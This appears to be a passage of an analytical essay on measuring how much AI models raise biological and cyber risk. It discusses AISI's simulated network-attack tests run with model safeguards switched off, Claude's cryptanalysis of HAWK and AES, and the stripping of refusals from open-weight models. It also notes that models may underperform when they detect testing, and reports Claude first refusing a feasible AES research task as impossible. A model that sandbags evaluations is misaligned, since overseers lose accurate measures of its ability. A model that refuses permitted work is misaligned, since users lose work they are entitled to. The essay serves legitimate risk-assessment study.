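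Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, but complained that Anthropic had not explained what result would have changed its conclusion. He also doubted that such exercises would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* also accepted Anthropic's verdict on an earlier version, but noted that it may have relied on fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing chemical weapons. Anthropic had disclosed no outside check of these findings, although it had let outsiders test for some other risks.

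### Which studies could detect a new capability?

Most of these studies measured how well people did in a fixed time, so the result can be the same whether AI let them do something they couldn't do before or only helped them do it faster.

| Study | Could it show a result new to the actor? | Could it show a saving of time? |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory | Only a large effect, because so few people finished | Yes, it recorded when people finished |
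| Zhang and colleagues, computer | Partly, because it tracked people's answers over time | Partly, for the same reason |
| Gupta and colleagues, attack plans | Only through experts' estimates of whether a plan would work | No |
| Anthropic, protocols | In principle, but the groups were small | No, the scores measured quality |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 | No, every team had the model | Only through graders' estimates |

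The computer study has the best evidence that AI did more than save time. Participants recorded their best answer at regular intervals. Their scores hardly improved over time without AI, but rose on most of the benchmarks with it. If the model had only saved time, one would expect the people without it to be slowly catching up. They might still have caught up over several weeks, or with a textbook and a teacher, but a few more hours would probably not have been enough.

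### What the trials could miss

Careful trials are slow, so models can change considerably before the results are published. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026. Participants had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 between June and November 2026, and this pace helps explain why its own exercises last 16 hours rather than eight weeks. A finding of little uplift goes out of date faster than a finding of large uplift, because later models will usually be more helpful. The laboratory trial is therefore good evidence about novices using mid-2025 models, but rather weak evidence about novices today.

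Trials can also underestimate a model if participants use it badly. Evaluators call drawing out a model's full ability *elicitation*. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a photograph for it to examine. But those who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so encouraging more use might not have changed much. The computer study has clearer evidence of weak elicitation, because the models often outscored the people using them. A determined attacker might have more practice than these volunteers, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case.

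Tests without human participants can have the same problem. In one of Anthropic's biological design tests, people had two to three hours, while Mythos 5.1 had two hours of computing tools and about $50 worth of text to read and write. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* estimates that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, and recommends giving the model a larger budget or showing how its score changes with a larger budget.

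A model may also recognize that it is being tested and give less help than it could. Anterola and colleagues suggest this may be why Opus 4.6 seemed less helpful than its predecessor. They have no direct evidence for this, and with such small groups, chance alone could explain the difference. But the concern is reasonable, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists undetected awareness of testing as a limitation of its assessment of whether its models are misaligned. The risk is probably greater in a short exercise about an obviously dangerous scenario than in the laboratory trial, where novices spent eight weeks asking the kinds of questions that any biology student might ask.

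## Is AI-assisted hacking new or only cheaper?

AI hacking is easier to measure than AI help with biological weapons, because researchers can build a private imitation of a company's network, let a model attack it and see whether it gets in. They also know what the model cost to run. It is harder to find out whether anyone could have managed the same break-in without the model, and what it would have cost them.

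### The Zero Energy test

In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports the results of a test on a simulated company network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network, so AISI built harder simulations. Zero Energy is the hardest so far, and AISI's staff did not plant a way in for the models to find. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defense agency, reviewed the design.

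AISI tried three OpenAI models on it, each working without human help:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. With 12 successes in 12 runs, the true success rate could still be as low as about 78%, but the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to be luck.

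The test conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not buy the same attack for $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A real company might have noticed an intruder within 15 hours. The test is good evidence that the model can find its way through a well-protected network, but weaker evidence that it could do so against people trying to stop it.

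The older model's failure is surprising, because it was already good at the separate skills. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on individual network-attack challenges and GPT-6 Astra averaged 100%. Small differences can matter in a long attack. If a break-in takes 30 steps and a model has a 94% chance of completing each one and cannot retry, it will finish only about 16% of its attacks. Real models can retry, and Zero Energy may have required skills that Irregular did not test. But an evaluator who looked only at the separate scores might have concluded that the newer model added very little.

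### What would a human team have cost?

AISI said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models Critical for cyber capability. That rating does not depend on whether people could already do what the models can do.

To find out whether the models did something new, someone would have to give Zero Energy to human experts with the same starting access and time them. The abstract of the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes an evaluation of three models, with no human team for comparison.

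To compete with the model on price, a person paid Bankston and Soltani's $50 an hour would have to finish in about three hours and 20 minutes, which is the time $168 buys. At $150 an hour, which may be closer to what a skilled security tester charges, the limit would be 67 minutes. One person seems very unlikely to break that quickly into a network that specialists had spent five months securing. The model would also pass Bankston and Soltani's tenfold test if the job took people more than 34 hours at the lower rate, or about 11 at the higher one.

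So the model is almost certainly cheaper than people, but that comparison assumes that people would succeed. If no human team could have broken in within a realistic budget, the capability would be new. I would guess that some teams could have, since governments and criminals have broken into well-defended networks for decades, but testing that guess would require a control group.

Human times exist for smaller tasks. Digital Today reported in spring 2026 that GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve a problem that AISI estimated could take an expert about 12 hours. A human could do the task, so the model saved time, working about 70 times as fast. But this comparison covers only one problem and relies on an estimate of the expert's time. Attacks on networks are harder to compare because they can take days and require people with different specialties.

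### The flaw in HAWK

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a result that is easier to compare with human work. HAWK is a *digital signature scheme*, a method that lets a computer check that a message or website is authentic. Its designers meant it to stay secure against future quantum computers, which could break most of the schemes now in use. They submitted it to a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, where it survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Claude Mythos Preview then found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 in usage.

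The attack cuts HAWK's effective key size in half. For HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, it reduces the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2<sup>64</sup> operations to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break. Users could restore the intended security by doubling the key size, but that would remove much of HAWK's appeal.

HAWK is a stronger candidate than Zero Energy for a result that is new to the world, because experts had looked for weaknesses during two years of review and had good reasons to report any they found. That review serves as a rough control group, but not a very good one, since nobody seems to have recorded how many hours the reviewers spent or how many worked on this question. Someone might also have found the flaw and kept it secret.

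The price is weak evidence either way. At $50 an hour, $100,000 would pay one person for 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. If a good specialist could have found the flaw in a year, Claude saved a lot of time but perhaps no money. Earlier researchers had also proved that a certain mathematical property would make such an attack possible, without showing whether HAWK had it. They had done part of the work, and someone might have finished it without Claude.

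As far as is publicly known, Claude was the first to find this attack, but people could already find serious flaws late in these competitions. In an earlier one, researchers showed that a candidate called SIKE could be broken in an hour on a laptop. If Claude can do similar work on many schemes at once, the larger change may be that more schemes get a thorough review.

### What the researchers contributed

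The Anthropic researcher who worked on HAWK had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the relevant branch of cryptography. Most of the researcher's advice to Claude was about managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software to use to check calculations. Several copies of Claude worked together. One rejected the central idea too early, but another picked it up and made it work.

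The capability was probably new for someone like this researcher. It is harder to say whether it would have been new for a leading specialist, who might have needed the model only to save time. The researcher also had an unreleased model and a large budget, which few outsiders would have had.

A second project shows that a nonexpert can help an AI system considerably while giving it little technical advice. A researcher asked Claude to improve on published attacks against a weakened version of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which is used throughout the internet. Claude at first refused to make a serious attempt, on the grounds that progress was impossible. The researcher told it to look for original ideas, and later sent a few more messages telling it not to settle for easy findings or change the target. Claude eventually found an attack 200 to 800 times as fast as the previous best.

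This project also cost about $100,000 in usage, not counting the researchers' wages. They spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to check the result and write it up. Two people needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because they could run it and see whether it recovered the key.

The faster attack on AES is new mathematics, but nobody can use it to read anyone's messages. It applies to only 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds of scrambling, and an attacker would first need to get 2<sup>105</sup> chosen messages encrypted.

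### Could an earlier model have done it?

When a company announces that its new model has found a serious flaw, a natural test is to give an older or smaller model the same problem. If that model also finds the flaw, the new one may have added less than it seemed.

The security company Xint tried seven generally available models on a critical bug in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. The bug was not in the models' training data. According to Xint's *The falling cost of a hack*, models could not find it in May, but one found it for $43 in July and another for about $4 in September. The best model from some months earlier had spent 25 hours and $350 and failed, while the cheapest successful search took 13 minutes.

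These figures include both kinds of change. The models went from failing to succeeding between May and July, and the price of success then fell by a factor of ten by September. However, Xint sells AI tools for finding such bugs, and it tested only one bug. The older model also might have succeeded if Xint had spent $3,500 on it instead of $350.

The result depends heavily on how much information testers give the model. Xint says it pointed the models at a known bug, which doesn't tell us how much code they had to search or what clues they had. A tester could give a model an entire program, the file containing the flaw, or just the faulty lines with a question about what is wrong. The last task is far easier because someone has already found the faulty code.

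Suppose a program has 10,000 small sections of code, one of which contains a serious flaw. A small, cheap model recognizes the flaw when shown that section, but also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless sections. It would pass a test on the faulty section alone, but running it on the whole program would produce about 500 false alarms. If each took an hour to check, at $50 an hour, checking them all would cost about $25,000. The model would have reproduced the diagnosis of the flaw but not the search for it, which may have been the expensive part.

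An older model's success with hints can still be useful evidence that someone who already knows roughly where to look may not need the newest one. For that person, the right baseline for judging the newest model is the older model plus what they know, and for an amateur with no idea where to start, it is the older model alone.

A failure can also be misleading. If the researcher on the AES project had stopped after Claude's first refusal, a tester could have recorded that Claude Mythos Preview could not improve the attack. Similarly, an older model that fails after one attempt may need a better prompt or more time. A fair comparison would give every model the same hints, tools and budget, and report how the results change as each increases.

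AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5 with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro on tasks that both solved reliably. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, the average cost was about $12.50 for Opus and 28 cents for DeepSeek, a 45-fold saving. On these tasks, DeepSeek only made an existing capability cheaper, because the older Opus could already solve them.

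### What attackers have gained so far

On November 24, 2026, the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that criminals and other attackers were using software that let AI agents do much of the work. The agency said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were "new or novel" and that the agents' tools offered "no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker could already get. In the same post, it also described an "uplift in capability" because the agents worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run.

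Those statements are consistent if the uplift is a cheaper capability. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had made a similar point earlier that month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as saying that the danger had grown because attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a once unimaginable scale, not because AI had "invented new ways to attack us". This resembles the FBI's position when GPS trackers became cheap.

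About a week later, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The models involved help explain the change in tone. The November warning was about attacks that had happened, many of them using cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Zero Energy tested a leading model with its safeguards off. Ordinary criminals' attacks in the fall are therefore a poor guide to what they could do with an unrestricted model of that quality.

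The NCSC's baseline was a typical attacker. A tool that offers that attacker nothing new may still let someone with much less skill carry out an attack for the first time. Counting attacks would not show whether this had happened, because the total could also rise if existing criminals attacked more often.

### From test scores to estimated losses

Risk models try to connect what an AI system can do in a test with what criminals might do in the world. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine of them, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model estimates yearly losses much as Anterola and colleagues do, but splits the number of attempts into two factors:

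expected loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 groups each attack 20 small companies a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $500,000 of damage per success. The expected loss is $50 million a year. If AI increases this to 120 groups, 25 attempts each and an 8% success rate, the loss rises to $120 million. Murray and colleagues call the 1.5-fold increase in attempts *volume uplift* and the 1.6-fold increase in the success rate *efficacy uplift*.

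They also looked for *target uplift*, which is attackers' ability to go after larger or better-defended victims than before. Of their measures, this comes closest to measuring a result that is new to the attacker. They found no clear sign of it for ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand payment. The results for attacks on infrastructure were mixed.

To estimate the chance of success, Murray and colleagues divided each attack into necessary stages and multiplied the chances of completing them, as in the 30-step example. The baseline assumed that attackers got little or no benefit from AI. They then asked experts how each number would change if attackers had a model that could solve certain tasks from two benchmarks. Finally, a computer repeatedly drew values from the experts' ranges to produce a range of possible losses.

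The best AI systems of late 2025 increased the estimated loss in seven of the nine scenarios. But human experts gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine gave estimates. For the other scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts, and one human checked its answers for implausible values. Claude also assessed the ransomware scenario, where the human experts predicted much larger increases in risk than the simulated ones did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

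Estimated losses fell for espionage by top state agencies and for ransomware attacks on large companies. Claude's imaginary experts thought that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. They also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average by removing some of the most extreme losses. The apparent decrease may therefore reflect the method more than any real effect on attackers.

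Phishing had the largest estimated increase, which makes sense because a language model can write convincing personal messages. But neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so the estimate depends on someone's guess about how well skill at hacking puzzles predicts skill at fraud.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They hope that publishing the numbers will help experts pinpoint their disagreements. That is reasonable, and the models are useful for showing whether a predicted loss comes from more attempts or more successes. But the researchers assume that every attacker in a scenario makes full use of an AI system without safeguards, and the systems they considered are now out of date. In late 2025, the best result they used for one of the benchmarks, a set of real software flaws, was 12.5%. Their estimates for an AI system that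 could solve all the benchmark tasks were significantly higher and are probably more relevant today.

### What defenders gain

The prediction that more attacks will succeed also assumes that defenses will not improve. Defenders can use many of the same models and have a legal right to examine their own systems. Horne said that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of Linux, an operating system used on many servers, had fixed more than a thousand in its core in one month.

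Using AI to find more software flaws could make people safer or less safe, depending on how quickly software makers fix them. Suppose that without AI, attackers would find 100 flaws in a year and software makers would fix 20 before attackers could use them, leaving 80 to exploit. With AI, attackers find 300. If software makers fix 80% of those in time, attackers have 60 left to exploit, fewer than they would without AI. If software makers fix only half, attackers have 150.

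The discovery of the attack on HAWK helped defenders. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about it in June, a month before publishing it, and no one was relying on the scheme to protect real data. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes HAWK as experimental. The purpose of the competition is to find such flaws before a scheme goes into use. The HAWK attack, the result with the best claim to be new to the world, therefore added little or no immediate risk, while the much more familiar attacks that the NCSC described were already affecting organizations.

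For now, attackers may be able to use AI more freely than defenders. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that automated defenses would struggle to keep up. An attacker can usually let an agent fail many times, but a hospital cannot let one mistake a nurse for an intruder and shut down the hospital's computers. A fix also protects only those who install it, and some organizations take months to do so.

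At the time of Chismon's warning, software makers were releasing fixes at record rates, but officials had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC reported a rise two months later, but said organizations could have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen by following standard security practice. It also found that the AI agents were easy to detect, although future ones might be stealthier.

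Defenders can also get the strongest closed models before attackers have an unrestricted equivalent. The AI Security Institute calls the delay before open-weight models catch up "preparation time", but it helps only defenders who use it to find and fix their weaknesses.

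## Should a model be compared with the models already released?

A developer about to publish a model's weights can often point to similar models that people have already downloaded. If those models are the baseline, the new release may add little risk. But the new model then becomes part of the baseline for the next release, and nobody can take it back if the estimate of its risk was wrong.

### What a developer gives up

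*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published that August, because it has no control over the copies people have downloaded. When the paper was written, people were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month.

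OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train it to stop refusing. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions without guardrails appeared after the release. An evaluator therefore has to assess both the published version and what an attacker could turn it into.

### How OpenAI assessed gpt-oss

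OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the two questions the company asked before the release. The first, about absolute capability, was whether attackers could retrain the larger model to reach the High level of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The second, about marginal risk, was whether publishing that model would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

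In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained private copies of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but could not build such a model from scratch.

OpenAI first compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had rated below High. In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On four outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the two were about equal on average. In cybersecurity, o3 matched or beat the retrained model on every test, and neither could break into any of the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High, even after this training.

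The second comparison was with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the best of the four at biology. It was clearly ahead on a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures and scored about three to five points above DeepSeek on SecureBio's tests. But on most tests, at least one of the open models scored about as well as the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to publish. In the abstract of a later conference version, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) concluded that the net new harm from the release was limited.

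### What depended on the comparison

For biology, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. This version stood in for what an attacker might get from the public o3 by tricking it or by splitting a dangerous question into harmless ones. If the public version's safeguards worked well, attackers were getting less help from it than the comparison assumed, and gpt-oss would have given them more new help than the comparison suggests. This does not affect the answer to OpenAI's first question, because there o3 served only as an example of a model below High.

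Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss but tested the other three open models as their developers had published them, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those three. If anything, this biased the comparison against gpt-oss, which strengthens their conclusion.

The date of the baseline mattered more. OpenAI's High threshold in biology is measured against the tools of 2021, but the second question compared gpt-oss with the open models of mid-2025, which were already far better than anything from 2021. Similar scores show that gpt-oss added little to what those models could do, but not how much all of them together had added to the tools of 2021.

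Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI based its decision on "a moving target" and made it without outside oversight. OpenAI had asked outsiders for feedback, including SecureBio and the nonprofit evaluator METR, but it made the decision itself. Within weeks, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests. Either company could now cite gpt-oss as evidence that its own model added nothing new.

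### Ten small steps

Six months before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warned in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that it is "bad risk management policy" to let each open release depend on a comparison with earlier ones. They argued that the total risk could grow exponentially while each increase looked small, though they accepted that comparing a new model with existing ones can be useful.

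Suppose developers agree never to publish a model that is more than 20% more capable than the best open model available. Ten releases follow, each 15% more capable than the last. All ten comply, but the result is:

1.15<sup>10</sup> ≈ 4.05

If each of ten successive models is 15% more capable than the last, the tenth is about four times as capable as the model people had at the start. If each model is assessed only for its 15% increase, nobody has assessed the fourfold increase.

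Small steps are also much harder to measure than the total increase. Suppose that 5% of novices can complete some dangerous task with the original model, and that each release raises the success rate by 15%. The rate would be 5.75% after the first release and about 20% after the tenth. A trial would need roughly 14,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the first step, but only about 70 in each group to have the same chance of detecting the whole increase. The largest public trial of laboratory work had 153 people in total, so ten developers could each run a trial of that size and honestly report no significant difference from the previous model.

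Raman and colleagues suggest that developers guard against this by requiring the upper end of the confidence interval, not just the average, to be below the threshold. In that laboratory trial, the interval for the effect of AI on novices' success ran up to 2.62. If the limit had been a doubling, the trial would not have been enough to clear the models, and the developers would have had to run a larger one.

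The example shows only that a series of marginal assessments can miss the total. It does not show that ten releases would be dangerous, because harm may not rise in proportion to ability, particularly if attackers still lack materials or defenses improve in the meantime. Wallace and colleagues, whose own method is marginal, advised developers to consider absolute risk too, because a series of open releases could reach a High or Critical level without any single release being a clear jump.

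### Does it help to withhold a model if an equal one is available?

The usual reply is that a developer can only decide about its own model. If attackers can already download an equal one, keeping the new one closed disadvantages legitimate users without stopping the attackers. This argument is correct when the models are equal, and a fixed baseline does not refute it. But people have sometimes assumed too early that the models are equal.

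Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued in June 2026 that progress in open models had made it pointless to debate withholding Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, reported that the best open models AISI had tested were about as good at hacking as closed models from four to seven months earlier. That gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

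AISI gave the models 70 short tasks and a simulated attack of 32 steps, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On the long attack, it got about as far as Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI treats the long attack as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also notes that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large advances in April, and that its results cannot show when open models will match them.

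So there was no equal open model in July, at least for hacking. AISI and its American counterpart later jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found it better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

Publishing a model's weights can add harm even if an equal open model is certain to arrive within months. If publication would lead to an extra $40 million of harm a year, and someone else will publish an equal model in five months, publishing now adds about $17 million of harm. It could add more if harm is highest in the early months, before defenders have fixed the weaknesses that the model can find.

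Models with equal scores can also differ in price. AISI estimates that a full run of the long attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek did not get as far. An open model that adds no new capability may still let attackers make many more attempts for the same money.

The reply has another weakness when several developers use it at once. If two companies have equally capable unpublished models and each expects the other to publish, each can conclude that its own release adds nothing, and both go ahead. Together the two releases add a great deal, but neither company counts that addition. A developer should therefore count only models that people can already download, not those it expects rivals to release.

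MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, doubts that a published model has to stay easily available. Many people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face, or run models on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all these companies. He compares restricting access to models with gun control, which governments enforce even though some criminals still get guns. The comparison works best for amateurs and models too large to run at home. It is less convincing for a foreign government or a criminal group with its own servers, and MacCarthy concedes that enforcement abroad would need international cooperation, especially with China.

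### The likeness to "general public use"

This dispute resembles the one about the last element of *Kyllo*, in which the Supreme Court held that using a thermal imager on a home was a search partly because the device was "not in general public use". That protection could disappear once thermal imagers became common. Similarly, a model's marginal risk falls as comparable models spread, even though its capabilities stay the same.

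The comparison is better justified for AI models than for surveillance tools. An officer who scans someone's home learns something about that person's private life whether or not the neighbors own thermal imagers, so other people's ownership of the device is a weak reason for dropping the warrant requirement. But the models attackers already have are directly relevant to how much a new one helps them, since an attacker with an equal model gains little from a second.

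The AI version is also worse because a developer that publishes a model changes the baseline by itself, and can then use the new baseline to justify its next release. Police who buy a thermal imager hardly affect how common such devices are. A court could also overturn its rule and require warrants again, but a developer cannot recall published weights.

Neither standard specifies how common is common enough. gpt-oss has millions of downloads a month, but a download count does not show who can use a model for a particular purpose. A company with a data center can run a very large model that an amateur with a laptop may, in practice, be unable to use. Publishing a smaller model that is just as capable would then add little for the company but might give the amateur something new.

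### Ways to stop the baseline from rising

One remedy is to fix the baseline at a date, as OpenAI did with 2021. In the example of ten releases, suppose no open model may be more than twice as capable as the one available at the start. The fourth release would be allowed at 1.75 times the starting capability, but the fifth would exceed the limit at 2.01 times. The step-by-step comparisons missed this cumulative increase because they measured each release only against the one before it.

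But if a developer in another country publishes the fifth model anyway, a fixed baseline still requires everyone else to hold back models of the same quality, even though attackers already have one. The baseline measures how much AI has added in total, not how much one more release would add.

Another remedy is a baseline without AI. Raman and colleagues favor this for studies of uplift, and California's SB 53 similarly leaves other foundation models out of its comparison. This avoids having to choose a year, and the baseline can still reflect better textbooks or laboratory equipment. It has the same drawback as a fixed date once capable models are widespread, and researchers will find it harder to recruit people who work without AI.

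A third possibility is to limit how much all open releases together may add before someone has to assess the total. This addresses the objection most directly, but no developer can administer it alone. A government institute would have to keep the count, test every important open model in the same way, and decide who may use the allowance. If the limit were a doubling, the first four developers in the example would use most of it and the fifth would have to stop, although its model added no more than each of theirs. Developers would then have a reason to rush. It would be better if reaching the limit triggered a full assessment instead of an automatic ban.

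Raman and colleagues also want open models to stay well below the ability of human experts, perhaps at half their level. Leading models already score more than twice as high as experts on the practical virology test, so developers would have to keep any model that capable closed. That may be too strict, since novices in the laboratory trial gained much less from AI than written tests suggested. Setting such a ceiling requires a test that predicts what people can do in practice.

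It is probably most reasonable to measure every open release against a fixed baseline, and to give credit for an existing model only if the people in question can already download and run it and someone has tested it against the same baseline. The second condition would exclude most models now. In the RAND study *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four evaluation practices suited to the particular risks of open models and reviewed 37 families of open models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four standards and most met none, so a developer who compares a new model with these is mostly comparing it with models that nobody has properly measured.

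### When a rival goes first

Some companies have written the moving baseline into their safety policies. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

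That last condition may protect very little. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 out of 100 attempts at misuse and a rival's stop 50. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 60 and still be more protective than the rival, but 40 attempts in 100 would succeed instead of one. Whether OpenAI could make this change would then depend on whether it meaningfully increased the overall risk. If attackers can freely use the rival's model, OpenAI could argue that it did not. One company's weak safeguards could therefore lower the standard for every company with a similar clause.

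Anthropic's original policy was stricter. According to GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive explained the change by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

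Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic no longer committed to holding back a potentially unsafe model if someone else had released one first. The change was less abrupt than this complaint suggests. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, points out that Anthropic had always warned in earlier versions that it might abandon key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

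These clauses are understandable, because a company that stops alone may lose customers without making anyone safer. They would be easier to defend if they treated rivals' open and closed models differently. If a rival withdraws or repairs a closed model, a company that relaxed its safeguards because of that model should restore them. An open model is a more lasting reason to change the baseline, but only for people who can use it.

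### Open models and government review in the United States

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary process in which developers give the government early access to their most capable models for cybersecurity testing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that the framework covered only closed models, provided for a 30-day review before release, and stated that nothing in it should restrict open models after release.

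Excluding open models from review is odd if the purpose is to find dangers early, because a developer cannot fix an open model after releasing it. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during cybersecurity testing through a testing contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and under the reported rules that decision would have exempted the newer model from review.

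One explanation for the exemption is that a voluntary process was unlikely to reach the Chinese developers of many leading open models. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the consulting firm Monument Advocacy, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen. That is a fair point about those models, but it doesn't justify exempting American ones. MacCarthy partly attributes the exemption to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology companies. He agrees with them that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but thinks developers should still have to test for risks and reduce them.

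The White House may have changed its position within days. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), citing WIRED, reported on August 13 that officials were preparing to include open models in the testing framework once they reached "frontier-level capabilities". The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check what it covered.

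Much would depend on what "frontier-level" means. If it means as good as the best closed models, the baseline rises as those models improve. An open model could be more capable than any earlier downloadable model and still avoid review, because the closed models had moved further ahead. With open models four to seven months behind, that could happen with every release. A rule that compared open models with earlier open models, or with a fixed level of ability, would bring such releases under review.

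Industry groups are still pressing lawmakers to keep open models available. Dille reported on December 2 that the Business Software Alliance had cited benefits across many industries, including lower costs (*Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026). Those benefits are a good reason to avoid a general ban on open models, but a 30-day review would delay the benefits by only a month. For a dangerous model, that month would be the government's last chance to ask the developer to keep the weights private.

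## Can the courts' tests improve an uplift assessment?

A reviewer with 30 days to examine an open model before its release would have to decide early what to compare it with. The surveillance cases can help with that choice, because the judges had to compare police who had a tool with police who did not.

Nobody seems to have applied the courts' tests to AI uplift in print. The closest legal work comes from scholars who wanted judges to use numbers. Bankston and Soltani, who proposed the tenfold rule, also describe law professor Paul Ohm's idea that the police should have to produce statistics on how a new technology affects their investigations. Ohm suggested that solving a crime should take as long, on average, as it did in the past, which would mean measuring a tool's uplift to the police and then canceling it. Researchers who model AI risk have also combined cost with capability, but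 without drawing on surveillance law. The questions in this table are an inference from the cases, and no court or developer has adopted them.

| Legal source | Question for an evaluator | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
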